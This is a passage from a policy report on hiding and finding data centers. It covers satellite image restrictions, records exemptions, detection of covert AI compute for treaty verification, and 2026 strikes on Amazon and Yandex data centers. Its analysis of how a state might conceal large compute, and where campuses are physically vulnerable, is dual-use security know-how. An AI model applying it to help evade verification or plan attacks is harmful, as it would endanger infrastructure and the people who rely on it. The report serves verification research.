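| Where a ship or aircraft is now | Hides it almost completely | Hides it, and its past movements too |
| What a recent strike damaged | Hides it for two weeks | Hides it unless another source has pictures |
| How far construction has progressed | Makes little difference | Leaves outsiders to estimate |
| Where an existing building is | None | None, if older pictures are available |

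OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is in the region that Planet restricted, but its location is still public. Epoch AI updated its page on the site, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, on November 23, 2026, but the page's only high-resolution picture dates from November 16, 2025, and shows two partly built buildings. To judge their progress since then, Epoch AI compared them with Khazna's data center in Ajman. The Abu Dhabi buildings had looked three to six months behind that site but were going up faster, so Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operating by December 2026, with 200 megawatts of IT power.

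An outsider therefore knows where the campus is but has to guess whether it is running. The restrictions may not be why there is no newer picture, because more than three months passed between that picture and the start of the war, and Epoch AI doesn't buy new pictures of every site on a regular schedule. Still, the page shows what a searcher loses without new pictures. A 14-day delay would have mattered far less, since Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings took about a year and a half to build.

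Withholding new pictures can still protect a known data center in wartime. After a strike, an attacker wants to know whether it destroyed the cooling equipment or only damaged a wall. Without a recent picture, the attacker may waste a second strike or wrongly assume that the first one worked. This applies to the Amazon data centers hit in the Gulf in 2026, though their customers also had an interest in knowing the damage. But a state can still check the damage if it has its own satellites or an ally willing to share pictures.

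A building started after the restrictions began would be better hidden, because no older picture would show it. A large project that started in the Gulf in April 2026 might be missing from Planet's public pictures. It would still appear in Sentinel-2's free but coarser pictures, which the European limits delay by at most a day or so.

### How maps become outdated or blurred

Most people look for a building on a map service such as Google Maps, which doesn't show live pictures. The service combines pictures from many suppliers and dates into one continuous map, and each patch stays until the service replaces it. A data center may be missing because the latest patch predates its construction. In late September 2026, widely shared posts claimed that Google had updated its pictures of Gaza, but Godin (2026) found in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins* that some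 of the pictures were not new. Bellingcat obtained more recent pictures from other sources.

Either the image supplier or the map service can deliberately blur a site. Map services often show blurred pictures of sensitive military and government sites. A legal limit on resolution has a similar effect over a whole country, and the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment set such a limit for Israel. Bianet's *Gazze'nin önce-sonra görüntüleri neyi gösteriyor, neyi gizliyor?* (2026) argues that the Israeli army, American license rules and technology companies still determine how sharp the public's pictures of Gaza are and when they appear.

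Blurring a data center on a map service would hide its cooling units and generators better than its location. A searcher who sees a blurred patch among sharp fields can infer that someone considers the place sensitive, and another map service may show it clearly. Blurring the roof could make it harder to estimate the site's power or plan an attack on its equipment, at least for someone who won't pay a few hundred dollars for a commercial image. Blurring works best if the service does it before anyone takes an interest in the building, and also blurs the older images that users can view in Google Earth.

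### Exempting records as critical infrastructure

Governments can also withhold records that reveal where data centers are. American public records laws already contain security exemptions, which a legislature could extend to data centers by classifying them as critical infrastructure, meaning facilities whose failure would seriously harm the public. Such exemptions can be narrow, as two federal rules show.

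The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security from disclosure, even under state public-records laws. It doesn't cover information that a company submits to get a permit, so an operator can't use it to hide an application for backup generators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, withholds engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack on energy infrastructure. This protection excludes information that only gives a facility's general location, so it might cover a detailed drawing of a data center's substation but not the address of the campus.

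The recent state measures on data centers are limited too. Florida's confidentiality lasts one year, which is long enough for a land purchase but not for a building that will operate for decades. North Dakota's proposed amendment would only keep existing protections for confidential information. A broader exemption covering every record of a data center's location would also face a federal obstacle, because the Clean Air Act makes it hard to keep a site's location out of an air permit.

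The best argument for a broad exemption is that permits, deeds and utility filings can reveal more together than separately. An official deciding on a single request can't know which other documents the requester already has, and a broad exemption would remove the need to guess. It could also protect small sites that no directory lists. And it would prevent anyone from getting a complete list of a state's data centers with one request, which would save an attacker far more work than getting a single permit.

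A blanket secrecy rule would also withhold the water, power and pollution figures that residents need, and officials could use it to avoid embarrassing questions. It would not hide records already in circulation. Business Insider's national map covers permits issued through 2025, so a state that closed its files in 2027 would mainly hide data centers that applied later. A legislature could protect those sites with less harm to the public by exempting floor plans, security procedures and detailed electrical drawings from disclosure, while keeping locations and total water use, power use and pollution public.

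## Whether a gigawatt campus could be concealed

Withdrawing pictures and permits from public view does little to hide a campus that satellites have already photographed, so an owner who wants secrecy has to hide the site from the start. A covert data center is one whose owner hides its existence from other states or from inspectors. No gigawatt-scale example is publicly known, which could mean either that none exists or that the hiding has worked. Evidence on whether such a campus could be hidden comes from its physical needs, from three 2026 papers on finding hidden computing capacity, and from the history of secret nuclear plants.

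### What a gigawatt campus needs

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows what an owner would have to hide. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 its eight buildings had 824 megawatts of IT power and held chips equal to about 1,019,000 H100s. The table combines this with Epoch AI's other figures for the campus and scales them to 1,000 megawatts of IT power:

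| | Abilene | Scaled to 1,000 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 8 | about 10 |
| Total power, including cooling | 1,176 MW | about 1,430 MW |
| Computing capacity | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | about 1.24 million |
| Land | 875 acres | about 1,060 acres |
| Cost of buildings and equipment | $31.2 billion | about $38 billion |

Land and chips can vary more than power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a 2-gigawatt campus planned on 1,200 acres in Shackelford County, Texas, which is less land per gigawatt than at Abilene. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI projects 2.02 million H100-equivalents for the 1,000 megawatts of IT power planned in Abu Dhabi.

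The scaled-up campus would have to get rid of about 1,430 megawatts of heat, day and night. If it did so entirely by evaporating water, it would turn nearly 600 liters into vapor every second. Putting the computers underground or inside a factory would not reduce the amount of heat.

Construction takes thousands of workers and enough time for satellites to photograph the site many times. Crews had begun clearing land at Abilene by May 31, 2024, and the first building was fully running about 16 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started up around November 1, 2026.

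The owner also has to buy the chips from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the world's advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. A state could hide where its chips are, but it would have trouble hiding that someone had made and sold a million of them.

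### Hiding from the public and hiding from other states

Most of the secrecy in this industry comes from companies trying to hide their plans from rivals, landowners and residents. A company usually intends to announce its campus eventually, and it can't classify its permits or close the airspace over its land. A government can do both, and it can build on a military base where no county office holds a deed. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes how the Soviet Union built nuclear facilities in ten closed cities that didn't appear on maps.

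A government hiding a campus has to deceive better-equipped searchers than a company does. Reporters looking for a company's campus can file records requests and buy a few satellite images, while a rival state has its own satellites, spies and intercepted communications. The government also has more to hide. A company may be satisfied if outsiders see a large building and don't know who owns it, but a state that has promised not to build an AI campus has to keep any other state from recognizing what the building is.

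Some detection methods don't work against an uncooperative government. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that surveillance aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and that anyone monitoring electricity use needs help from the utilities. Satellites need neither, so they would probably be the main tool for a first search.

### Why a gigawatt is hard to hide

Epoch AI calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because a modern AI campus is much harder to keep secret. It says that thousands of construction workers from several organizations know about the site and are hard to vet. The cooling equipment is also large and has to stand outdoors, because the computers produce too much heat to blow out through the sides of a building.

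The argument about workers is weaker than it looks, at least for a state. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and still kept its purpose from most of the public, although Soviet spies learned a great deal about it. Cooling equipment is a bigger obstacle to secrecy, because anyone can now buy a satellite image that shows individual fans. The Manhattan Project did not face this problem, since no country could photograph Oak Ridge from orbit in 1944.

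The campus also needs other conspicuous equipment. Abilene has two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of 1 gigawatt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also ask suppliers, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. A state that makes its own transformers and chillers could avoid foreign suppliers' records, but ordering unusual quantities from its own factories would let more people learn of the project.

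An owner could save time by moving into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to Epoch AI, but the gas turbines outside soon drew residents' attention. An owner trying to stay hidden might be more careful, but it would still need a source for hundreds of megawatts of power.

These arguments are convincing for a campus on the scale of Abilene but less convincing for smaller sites, because a building that draws 10 megawatts doesn't need a gigawatt substation and needs only a small workforce.

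### What untraced chips leave room for

Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Even a site with 100,000 would have about a twelfth of the computing capacity of the scaled-up Abilene campus.

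They also estimate the largest hidden cluster that could exist, using Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips:

1. Start with 20.2 million chips in the world.
2. Subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch AI could trace to a particular company, which leaves 4.5 million.
3. Assume that further research could trace much of the remainder. This leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

The paper calls all these numbers "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to measure computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, so the 20.2 million could be a slightly later or broader count. The difference matters because modern chips have more computing capacity than an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million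 physical TPUv7s would have more than twice the capacity that the bound allows.

A million H100-equivalents would need about 810 megawatts of IT power at Abilene's efficiency, or about 500 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi. The bound is about as large as a gigawatt campus, so it doesn't rule one out on its own.

That figure is an upper limit, though, and probably far too high, since it would be correct only if one owner held every untraced chip in one place. Epoch AI attributes its "other" category largely to smaller cloud companies, along with research laboratories, government-backed projects and businesses that buy their own chips. CoreWeave, the largest of these smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. Most of the unlisted owners are therefore just too small or numerous for Epoch AI to list, and have no reason to hide from a foreign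 government.

The calculation also has weaknesses in the other direction. The 4.5 million includes 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China as a whole without naming owners. Tracing chips to an owner doesn't establish where they are, so a government could take over traced chips and move them. The figures also describe one moment. If the world's stock doubled and the untraced share stayed the same, the ceiling would double.

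Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the effects of active concealment are very uncertain. They expect intelligence agencies to find some sites that public researchers can't, but no public evidence shows how many.

### Finding hidden loads on the grid

Electricity use can help find computers that satellites can't see. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined how well an American regulator could find illegal AI training by analyzing power use across the national grid.

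The method relies on an energy balance. The power leaving a substation must equal the power that customers' meters record downstream, apart from small losses in the wires, so a gap suggests that someone is taking power without a meter. A metered computer cluster can also stand out because it runs around the clock, while most businesses use much less power at night. Parshall looked at 796 buildings with average loads of at least 50 kilowatts and found that only 6 had a similarly flat pattern. Most buildings in the sample were university or public buildings, so the share could be higher among factories and cold stores.

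Utilities already find hidden loads this way. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, an average of nearly 100 megawatts spread over thousands of sites. The utility, BC Hydro, analyzed readings from customers' meters and about 9,000 measuring points, and cut the theft by more than 80%. But nearly all the cases Parshall collected involved theft or household accounts that used far too much electricity. A company that pays its bill on a commercial meter would attract attention only if a regulator asked the utility to look.

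An evader could therefore put the computers behind the meter of a large factory. To see what this would take, Parshall considered a project that performs 10^27 calculations within two years, about twice as many as xAI used to train its Grok 4 model. The project would need about 20,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs roughly 1 kilowatt for itself and its share of the server, and cooling adds 60%, so the site would draw 32 megawatts.

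Parshall assumes that a host site could hide the extra load only if its own average load were at least five times as large, or about 160 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use 150 megawatts or more, and all belong to heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steel, metal smelting and semiconductor manufacturing. Inspectors could visit all fifty in a few months.

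The five-times rule is an assumption about what people would notice, not a measured limit. They might notice a smaller addition at a factory with steady output, or miss a larger one where electricity use varies widely from month to month. But the exact multiple hardly matters for a gigawatt campus. Under the rule, the Abilene campus would need a host that averaged 5,900 megawatts, and the scaled-up campus one that averaged 7,150. The Decoder puts New York City's consumption at roughly 5,000 megawatts, so either host would have to use more electricity than the city, and no American factory or refinery comes anywhere near that.

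Another data center might be a better hiding place. Parshall leaves data centers out of the list of hosts because inspectors would already be checking them under an agreement. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 2,263 megawatts of IT power for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest now planned. By the same rule, that campus could mask a fifth of its load, or about 450 megawatts. Inspectors would need to compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do to check that a plant has no hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends adapting that practice to data centers.

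A larger gap in Parshall's study is its assumption that the regulator can trust readings from the grid and from customers' meters. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's campus, but not when the government runs the secret project itself, because it can falsify the records.

Parshall also sets aside power that never enters the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats such power as a real possibility. It estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can already generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A state might be able to supply a site of that size covertly. The scaled-up Abilene campus would need about 11 times as much power.

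Gas is the more familiar choice for on-site power. According to Cleanview, which followed the work in permits and satellite images, Abilene's on-site turbines took 13 months to install. Their initial capacity was 360 megawatts, less than a third of what the campus needs. Generating all the power on site would require a large gas pipeline and release more heat. If the turbines turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, a campus drawing 1,430 megawatts would burn about 3,600 megawatts of fuel, all of which would end up as heat at the site. Off-grid power would therefore keep the campus's consumption off the utility's meters but make the site easier to spot from above.

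Steady power use doesn't prove that a site is training AI, either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, including sites of up to 500 megawatts. Smelters and paper mills also run day and night. An unexplained load is therefore only a reason for inspectors to visit.

### Under the sea, underground or in a factory

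Cooling with seawater would remove the need for outdoor chillers, and a few companies have put small data centers on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. It estimates that such a site would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods.

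Power and cooling seem manageable for an undersea campus, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts and seawater is an excellent coolant. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Some common repairs, such as unplugging and cleaning a network connector, require a person on site. Fewer than 1% of the 864 servers in Microsoft's experimental pod off Orkney failed in two years, but nobody could repair those that did, and the pod contained no AI processors. Teague and colleagues think only a well-funded state willing to accept high costs and long delays could make such a site work.

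An underwater campus would be hard to detect once it was running. The water it warmed would usually mix with the rest of the sea before it could raise the surface temperature by more than the natural variation. Hydrophones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers, so they would often have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make a similar hum.

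Building an underwater data center would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site needs. A few known shipyards make large pressure vessels. Satellites can watch both the ships and the yards, and repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

All this would be far more difficult at the scale of a gigawatt. At 2 megawatts per pod, the scaled-up Abilene campus would need more than 700 pods. The most ambitious commercial project, off the Chinese island of Hainan, has a long-term target of 100, and Teague and colleagues report only two commercial modules there so far.

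Teague and colleagues consider two other hiding places more likely than underwater sites. One is a mine or other underground space, where the owner could pass off construction as mining or civil engineering. The other is an ordinary-looking industrial building, which can take deliveries and employ technicians without arousing suspicion. People can enter either one to do repairs. Teague and colleagues think such sites might be easier to find than underwater ones once built, but that this probably matters less than the difficulty of hiding work at sea. They compare these options in general terms and don't test how well anyone could detect them.

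Large underground sites also have to release their heat, and thermal images might show the warm air shafts and cooling water. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, but someone has to place them close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Warm air from a vent at a 10-megawatt site could pass for that of a working mine, but a mine is unlikely to explain more than 1,400 megawatts.

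### Dividing the capacity among small sites

An owner who can't hide a campus might divide its computers among many buildings. The 1.24 million H100-equivalents in the scaled-up Abilene campus would fill 124 sites of 10,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below roughly that size. Developers can split a training run among distant sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall's calculations suggest that splitting a run this way adds little to the total computing needed unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections.

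Each additional site also gives searchers another chance to find one. If, for example, every site had an independent 2% chance of discovery, searchers would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 124. The chances wouldn't be entirely independent, since one state would design all the sites. A disguise that fooled inspectors at one site might fool them at every other, while a defector with a list could reveal all the sites at once.

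Parshall applies the same reasoning to random inspections. They are a good defense against a large project dispersed across many sites. A project of 10^26 calculations, spread as thinly as possible, would use about 130 sites among some 235,000 American businesses large enough to hide one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, and the US workplace safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Random inspections are a poor defense against a small project. A project a tenth that size would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

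These figures apply only if inspectors can enter the right building and always recognize the computers inside. A state running its own covert program could keep them out.

### How long secret nuclear plants stayed secret

States have hidden large industrial projects before, mostly to make material for nuclear weapons. Four well-known cases give a rough idea of how long such secrets can last:

| Project | Work began | How it became known | Time |
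|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | 1982 | International inspectors found it in 1991, after the Gulf War | About 9 years |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | An Iranian opposition group announced it in 2002 | About 2 years |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Israeli intelligence identified it in 2007, and Israel bombed it that year | About 6 years |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | American, British and French leaders announced it in 2009 | About 3 years |

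Intelligence agencies knew about the Iranian plants before the public did. American officials said in 2009 that they had known about Fordow for several years. The Syrian case is more worrying, because satellites photographed the building long before anyone established what it was. Its builders had hidden the shape of the reactor hall behind plain outer walls.

None of these projects resembled a running gigawatt campus. Centrifuge plants use comparatively little electricity, and the Syrian reactor never operated, so it gave off no heat. These projects are better evidence about sites of a few megawatts or tens of megawatts, the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten are least confident. Searchers also had fewer satellite images, since Planet's daily coverage of the Earth's land came later.

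Inspectors have detected violations more reliably when they had the right to look beyond the sites a state declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews the strongest verification systems that have been widely used and finds no known major failure. Those systems faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and detected all of them. Weaker earlier systems missed major violations. Before 1991, for example, international safeguards in Iraq concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, and Iraq's enrichment program was elsewhere. The record is encouraging but short, and it can't include violations that nobody has discovered.

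The nuclear comparison suggests that an AI agreement should give inspectors access to suspicious sites as well as registered data centers. Otherwise a state could comply at its registered data centers and train its models somewhere else.

### Why treaties and deterrence depend on detection

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the most advanced AI. A government will hesitate to sign one if it thinks a rival could cheat undetected. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that detection should be reliable and should happen before the cheating state gains any meaningful advantage.

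How early inspectors would have to find a secret site depends on its size. At the 40% utilization that Parshall assumes, the Abilene campus could perform 10^27 calculations in about two weeks, while Parshall's 20,000-chip site would need two years. Inspectors would therefore have to find a campus like Abilene before it started up. They should have a good chance, because Abilene's first building took 16 months to construct. They could find the smaller site a year after it started up and still interrupt the project, but they would be looking for something fifty times smaller.

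Proposed limits are far below either. Parshall discusses a draft agreement that would cover any cluster of more than about 16 H100-equivalents, a rack or two of equipment, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites could not find a cluster that small. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of an agreement to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory works at any scale, and if it succeeded, inspectors would only need to search for chips that had left the factory before the agreement began.

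Other researchers are fairly optimistic about monitoring large data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years, partly by installing monitoring hardware. That hardware can check only the data centers where it is installed, so states would still need to search for hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining satellite images, news reports and social media posts with inspections of suspect sites. This seems sensible, since an image can direct inspectors to a building and the inspectors can establish what is inside.

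Verification also carries a risk for the state that accepts it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a security publication, "the signal and the secret travel together", so an inspection can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a campus for hidden rooms also learns its layout and where its power comes in. Under such an agreement, governments would have to share information that operators now withhold from nearly everyone, and rely on guards and fences in case another government misused it.

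The same problem arises without a treaty. Some strategists propose that states deter one another from racing toward extremely powerful AI by threatening to sabotage or attack the projects. Teague and colleagues note that this deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's computing capacity. A threat against visible gigawatt campuses could be credible, but a state that believed it had safely hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents might not be deterred. It could also be dangerous for a government to believe wrongly that a rival had such a reserve, because it might conclude that restraint was pointless.

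### How to test whether hiding works

None of the three 2026 papers hid a data center and asked anyone to find it. A government could run that experiment. It could choose real sites of different sizes, disguise some of them, mix them with ordinary factories and mines, and give several search teams only the outline of a large region. It would record the share of sites each team found at each size, how long the search took, and how many ordinary buildings the team mistook for data centers. If teams found every undisguised 100-megawatt site but missed most of the disguised ones, the doubts about finding concealed sites would be justified. If they found nearly all of both, the 10-megawatt limit would deserve more trust.

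Such an experiment can't easily include a gigawatt campus, because nobody would build and hide one for a test. But a state could offer a military site that already has a large power supply, and searchers could try to work out its purpose from outside.

A cheaper test, which needs no disguise, would have two teams list the large data centers in the same country without sharing information. If one found 40, the other found 30, and 24 were on both lists, a standard estimate of the true total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. Together the teams would have found 46, so about four would be missing. The method tends to underestimate the total, because a site that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other too. It would still show whether public databases are missing only a few small sites or some large ones as well.

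Better accounting of chips would also help. If researchers could trace all but 50,000 of the world's H100-equivalents to known buildings, nobody could be hiding a gigawatt campus anywhere, because at today's efficiencies such a campus would need far more chips than that.

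## Whether knowing the location has helped attackers

If hiding a data center protects it, some attackers should have failed because they couldn't find the building. Before 2026, there were very few physical attacks to judge from. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026. The increase came mainly from the war with Iran and Russia's war against Ukraine. The world has more than 12,000 data centers, so this is about one attack for every 440, and the risk outside those wars is much lower.

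Attackers and investigators have published almost nothing about how the attackers found these buildings, so outsiders have to infer it from what was already public and what the attackers hit. The known cases can show where secrecy failed, but they are too skewed towards attackers who found a target to estimate how often it worked, because those who gave up left no damage and no court file.

### The plot against an Amazon data center in Ashburn

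In January 2021 an informant told the FBI that Seth Pendley, a Texan, had posted on a militia website about planning a "little experiment". Pendley replied "Death" when asked to elaborate, according to Washingtonian (2021), which drew on the criminal complaint. That month he told another informant he planned to blow up an Amazon data center. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers* reports that he sent this informant a list of data center addresses in late February and later showed the informant a hand-drawn map of one in Ashburn, Virginia, with routes in and out. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as a supplier. The FBI arrested him on April 8, after he collected fake devices. In October a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting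 to Attack Data Centers*.

Neither announcement gives a source for the addresses, but several were available. WikiLeaks had published a list of Amazon's sites in 2018, and web searches and map labels had revealed some of them earlier. Washingtonian reports that Pendley described 24 buildings. The leaked list has 38 sites in northern Virginia and 61 in the whole United States, so the mismatch is weak evidence that he was using another source.

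The list of addresses came less than two months after Pendley first mentioned the plan to the informant, and the search may have taken only an evening. He wanted to harm Amazon, so the correct address of any of its sites would have been enough. Secrecy could have stopped him only if it had covered every Amazon site he might find, including those reporters had already named.

Pendley failed because he confided in someone who called the police, and he did so before he sent anyone an address. One argument for keeping locations secret is that a longer search gives an attacker more time to make this mistake. In Pendley's case, a longer search would have given the FBI more time, but the informant was already in touch with him.

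Pendley also badly misjudged what the building did. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believed the FBI and the CIA used its servers. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that roughly 70% of internet traffic flows through northern Virginia as a whole, not through one Amazon building. Amazon's secrecy about what its data centers contain did not discourage him, and it may have let him believe the building was more important than it was.

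### The strikes of March 1, 2026

AWS places the availability zones in each region far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the AWS notice reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that in some cases the water used to put out fires did further damage.

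*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that two of the three AWS zones in the UAE went offline, along with many of the region's storage, computing and database services. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the strikes disrupted banks, ride-hailing and payments across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Other data centers had been attacked earlier; Microsoft has reported that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022.

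AWS has confirmed which sites were damaged. According to a second Fortune article (2026), Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted "to identify the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military". The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence work, but it probably keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, though the damaged buildings could have held contractors' data.

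Iran very probably knew which buildings were Amazon's, because drones damaged three of the company's sites in two countries on the same day, which is hard to explain as chance. How it knew has not been made public. WikiLeaks's list had no Gulf sites, but Amazon had operated in both countries for years, and Iran had its own satellite and plenty of time to look. Amazon's silence about the addresses may have made more work for Iranian intelligence, but it would probably have prevented the attack only by delaying the search for years.

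Iran's motive is also uncertain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington's military use of the data centers made them targets. An analysis from Georgia Tech puts more weight on the wider damage to society, such as the disruption to banks in the UAE. On either account, Iran chose the sites because of who owned them and what they supported. In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, Berkeley public policy professor Andrew Reddie said that for Iran an Amazon site "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". Removing Amazon's name from a building does not help if the attacker has already linked the building to Amazon.

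### Later strikes and disputed claims

Early in the war, Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google publishes a directory of its data centers and Amazon does not, but both companies were on the list.

On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. Other reports identified the company as Amazon, which declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The next day Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations, as Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens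 more attacks* reported. The Guard had chosen the target, so the ministry could not hide it from them by omitting the company's name, though it may have made the attack harder to assess by withholding the extent of the damage.

Whether Iran also hit an Oracle data center in Dubai is still disputed, so that case can't show whether Iran had the right address.

On July 21 the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). it-daily's *Iran Reports “Destruction” of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* initially found no independent confirmation, but two weeks later CNN reported the strike as fact and said satellite images showed extensive damage. The Guard had made the same claim in the same words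 in April, so at least one of the two claims was probably exaggerated.

The repeated attacks on Bahrain illustrate Peter Swire's point that a hidden defense works best the first time. Iran didn't need to repeat in July any work it had done to find Amazon's site in March.

### The Iranian video about Stargate

In a video on April 3, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesperson for Iran's central military headquarters, threatened retaliation if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The targets would include technology companies in the region with American shareholders, which would face "complete and utter annihilation", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. The video then turned to OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, then under construction. The Next Web (2026) reports that Iran had never before singled out the campus by name.

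According to Tom's Hardware, the video zoomed in on Google Maps to what looked like empty desert, with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." It then switched to a night-vision view of the same place that showed the whole campus. The Next Web describes the Google Maps view as blurred.

An outdated picture could explain the empty desert, even if Google did nothing to hide the campus. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, construction began around mid-2025, so a picture from early that year would show only sand.

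Other sources showed much more. OpenAI and its partners had announced the project in 2025. Epoch AI's page about the site has a sharp commercial picture taken more than four months before the video, and free Sentinel-2 pictures can also show large buildings. Anyone with an internet connection and a few hundred dollars could therefore have found everything Iran revealed. The night-vision look may have been only a visual effect, so it is weak evidence of where Iran got the picture. A day later, Planet indefinitely restricted images of the region, but this was too late to conceal the campus.

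The video worked as a threat because viewers believed Iran could hit the campus, and Iran could do so whether or not Google Maps showed it. In mid-October, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* still described the campus as threatened and did not list it among the sites hit. It also said the UAE was reportedly reviewing the plan, which originally covered ten square miles.

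### Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania

Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers in September 2026 left 100,000 households without a connection. Russia argued that Ukrainian military intelligence had used one of the sites, and Ukrainian companies began moving their data abroad, according to Morales (2026), in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

In October, Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, a Russian internet company that provides search, maps, payments and cloud computing. *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones damaged three of the company's data centers and disrupted digital services. One was Russia's largest data center, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, which Ukraine hit in its second strike in two days, according to *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (Tom's Hardware).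 Ukraine then hit another data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

Secrecy would have been unlikely to protect the Kaluga site. The site is well above the roughly 10 megawatts at which software can recognize data centers in satellite pictures, and Ukraine has both intelligence services and access to commercial pictures. Yandex had also published information about its three supercomputers, which the Council on Foreign Relations cites when it places them in the data centers that Ukraine struck. Nobody has shown that Ukraine used this information, and it probably didn't need to.

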